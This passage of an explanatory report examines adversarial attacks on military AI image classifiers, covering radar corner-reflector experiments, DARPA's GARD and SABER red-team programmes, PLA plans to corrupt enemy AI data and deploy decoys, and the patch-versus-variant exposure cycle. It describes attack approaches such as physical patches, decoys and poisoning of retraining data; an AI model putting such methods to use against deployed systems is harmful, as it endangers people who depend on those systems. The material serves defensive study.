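They add that once an army has detected an attack, it is "often trivial" to update the model against that specific example. Their best evidence comes from an experiment with corner reflectors, metal shapes that return radar pulses strongly and appear as bright spots in a radar image. They trained a model to find and identify vehicles in images made by placing MSTAR vehicles on larger backgrounds. It scored 57 out of 100 on a measure that combines both tasks. When they added a simulated foot-wide reflector to the centre of each vehicle, the score fell to 32. After they retrained the model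 on such images, it scored 56 with the reflectors present.

The repair worked, but it was an easy case because the researchers knew exactly what the attack was and could calculate how a reflector would appear on radar. They could therefore produce as many training examples as they needed. A reflector is closer to an engineered failure mode than to a learned vulnerability. An army that had lost track of some vehicles with an unfamiliar paint scheme would have a handful of pictures and no formula for generating others. It would have to guess which part of the paint mattered before it could make more examples.

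Zhang and colleagues also tested the retrained model on the same kind of reflector in the same position. They did not try larger reflectors, which they expect could hide a vehicle completely. Retraining could not help in that case, because the image would no longer contain information about the vehicle.

So their claim, as worded, is reasonable for one specific example. Their stronger claim, that an adversary can use an attack only once if the defender discovers it, would be true only if the patch also stopped close variants.

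### What have GARD and SABER tested?

DARPA started the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme because it wanted defences that would stop variants of an attack. DARPA (2019) noted that existing defences protected against specific attacks chosen in advance. DARPA's *GARD* page lists three aims: a theory of why machine learning is vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and more realistic tests.

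The programme's public results are mostly tools. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is a software library for building attacks and defences, and Armory is a testbed for running the same attacks against different defences. The APRICOT dataset helps researchers measure how well printed patches fool object detectors in real scenes. Google contributed a set of practice defences, each representing a common approach.

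By March 2024 GARD was winding down. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, called GARD's defences state of the art but gave no figures for how well they worked. An army can use the tools to measure whether a model resists a list of known attacks, but not to find out why it fails.

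DARPA started its next programme, SABER, to find out whether laboratory attacks work on military systems in the field. The call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), points out that most earlier experiments gave the attacker the model's weights and complete control over its input. In SABER, a "red team" that plays the enemy starts with no passwords or weights and has to obtain whatever it needs.

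The plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance. The red team may use printed patterns, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the attack works through the AI. Each exercise includes four experiments, and the first measures what existing techniques can do. DARPA will judge the red team by how effective its attacks are, how much they cost and how long they take.

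DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that the agency will vary how much the red team knows, from white-box access to what it calls "hidden-box". Comparing these conditions would repeat RAND's small experiment on real vehicles. The red team will also try to poison the data that the defenders use for retraining. This matters for the response cycle because an army that retrains quickly on battlefield pictures is using data that the enemy can influence.

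DARPA had apparently published no results from the SABER exercises by early December 2026. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for the programme in February. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the programme begins with four months of planning. If the schedule started with that contract, the first exercise would still be under way. The public may not learn much when it ends, because the programme is classified Secret and DARPA must approve any publication.

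Good results from SABER would not settle whether engineers could diagnose failures. The red team will give the defenders feedback, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. The exercises could still produce a set of failures in realistic systems with known causes, which researchers badly need. DARPA could give engineers the sensor recordings without the red team's notes, ask them what went wrong, and compare their answers with the notes.

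The engineers would have to examine much more than the model. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that an enemy can also attack the surroundings, the sensors, the data links and the pipeline that supplies training data. If someone has altered the images between the camera and the classifier, even a perfect explanation of the classifier's activations will not reveal the tampering.

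### What is China preparing?

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats an opponent's AI as a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* describes a three-part plan, set out in the military newspaper *PLA Daily* in May 2025, to corrupt the data an enemy's AI receives, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, and destroy or overload its computers. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists adversarial attacks and backdoors among the methods.

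In a training exercise at Zhurihe, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook them for real units, and its guns revealed their positions when they fired. That side lost more than half of its firing units before the controllers stopped the exercise. Chinese companies sell camouflage that works against cameras, radar and heat sensors, and one advertises inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

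These are accounts of doctrine, training and advertising, and they don't show that anyone has defeated a fielded American system. Most of the physical products would also deceive a human analyst. If an inflatable decoy fools a classifier, that may simply be because it looks like a radar vehicle. In that case, an engineer would waste time searching the network for a hidden flaw.

Decoys are easier to investigate than hidden vehicles because they leave a detection, a saved image and perhaps a crater with no wreckage. But at Zhurihe the evidence arrived after the guns had fired. The PLA also expects its own AI to fail. *PLA Daily* has urged training in which commanders practise spotting and overruling bad AI recommendations, which they can do without knowing what caused the error.

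### Who would give the engineer access?

In June 2026 DARPA and two partner agencies published *AI Forge*, a research agenda for military AI. It argues that many interpretability methods offer only correlations, while national security requires testable claims about which internal mechanisms cause a decision and how those mechanisms behave under stress. It also calls for ways to find the root cause of a failure without access to the model's internals, so DARPA evidently expects that investigators will sometimes have to work without the weights.

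Two of the agenda's proposals would help with the practical problems in this section. One is to keep tamper-evident records of a system's interactions, so that operators can analyse errors and assign responsibility. The other is to keep a full history of every model, including its training data, its updates and any parts that other AI systems wrote. Suppliers would compare each new version's behaviour with that of the last and sign each version cryptographically. The signature would let an engineer check that the weights on a recovered drone are the ones the supplier delivered.

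These are research topics and do not oblige suppliers to do anything. They were also at an early stage in August 2026, when GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's web portal, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. An army that needs access sooner would have to write it into its contracts. Useful terms would cover who may inspect the weights and training data after a failure, how long the supplier must keep old versions, what the system records, and how quickly each side must report an incident to the other.

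To work out why a classifier missed a tank, the engineer needs more than a report of the miss. They need the original frame, the model version and the sensor settings, and someone has to keep these records even after the first explanation seems to settle the matter. Anthropic, for example, could revise its first account of Claude's failures because it still had the transcripts.

Access also carries a risk, because each additional person who can inspect a model's weights and training data makes a leak more likely. Zhang and colleagues advise armies to protect these above all. In their own experiment, however, an attacker who already had the training data and the design gained only two more percentage points from the weights. If that held for a military classifier, hiding the weights from the army's own engineers would do more harm than good. SABER's comparison of access levels might show whether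 it holds. Meanwhile, engineers could work on the supplier's premises so that the weights need not leave the building.

### Can speed replace an explanation?

An army under attack has good reasons to act before it understands why a classifier is failing. It can withdraw the classifier and have people review the images, or retrain the model on the latest examples. Making each new disguise also takes effort, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that anyone would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the defender could find it within days. The enemy may not know that an old disguise has stopped working until it starts losing vehicles.

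Swapping in another model is less promising. Zhang and colleagues considered splitting the training data among several models and keeping the spares in reserve in case the enemy stole the one in use. With three models, each was only 10% to 12% accurate against an attacker who knew nothing about it, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data. The spares were weaker because each had less training data, and attacks still transferred to them.

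The case against relying on patches is that an enemy can change the attack slightly and attack again. KataGo's defenders retrained it but kept encountering new variants of the same ring. Budget documents quoted by DefenseScoop attribute the brittleness of existing defences partly to a focus on individual attack methods. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that real attackers keep looking for new methods and adapt them to particular defences.

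How much this matters depends on the timing. Suppose an army takes D days to detect an attack and R days to patch it, and the enemy then takes N days to field a variant. The army is exposed for this share of the time:

(D + R) / (D + R + N)

If detection takes ten days (D), repair takes seven (R) and the enemy needs 14 to produce a new variant (N), the army is exposed 55% of the time. Cutting repair to one day lowers that to 44%. Cutting detection to one day instead lowers it to 36%. If the enemy has prepared its variants in advance, N is close to zero and the army is exposed nearly all the time, however fast it works. A repair that removed the whole class of attack would end the cycle.

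Responding quickly is therefore a fair substitute for understanding when new variants are slow or expensive to make, as with huge painted patterns, but it works poorly when the enemy can print a new sticker every night. The wartime comparison also makes the argument for speed look stronger than it is, because radar engineers who had to respond quickly usually knew how the jammed radar worked.

Noticing the attack is the slowest step, and even a partial explanation can shorten it. Li, Yang and colleagues found that radar classifiers relied on the contrast between a vehicle and the ground around it. An engineer who knew this about a fielded classifier could send analysts the pictures with unusual contrast first, instead of checking at random, before anyone had reported a missed vehicle.
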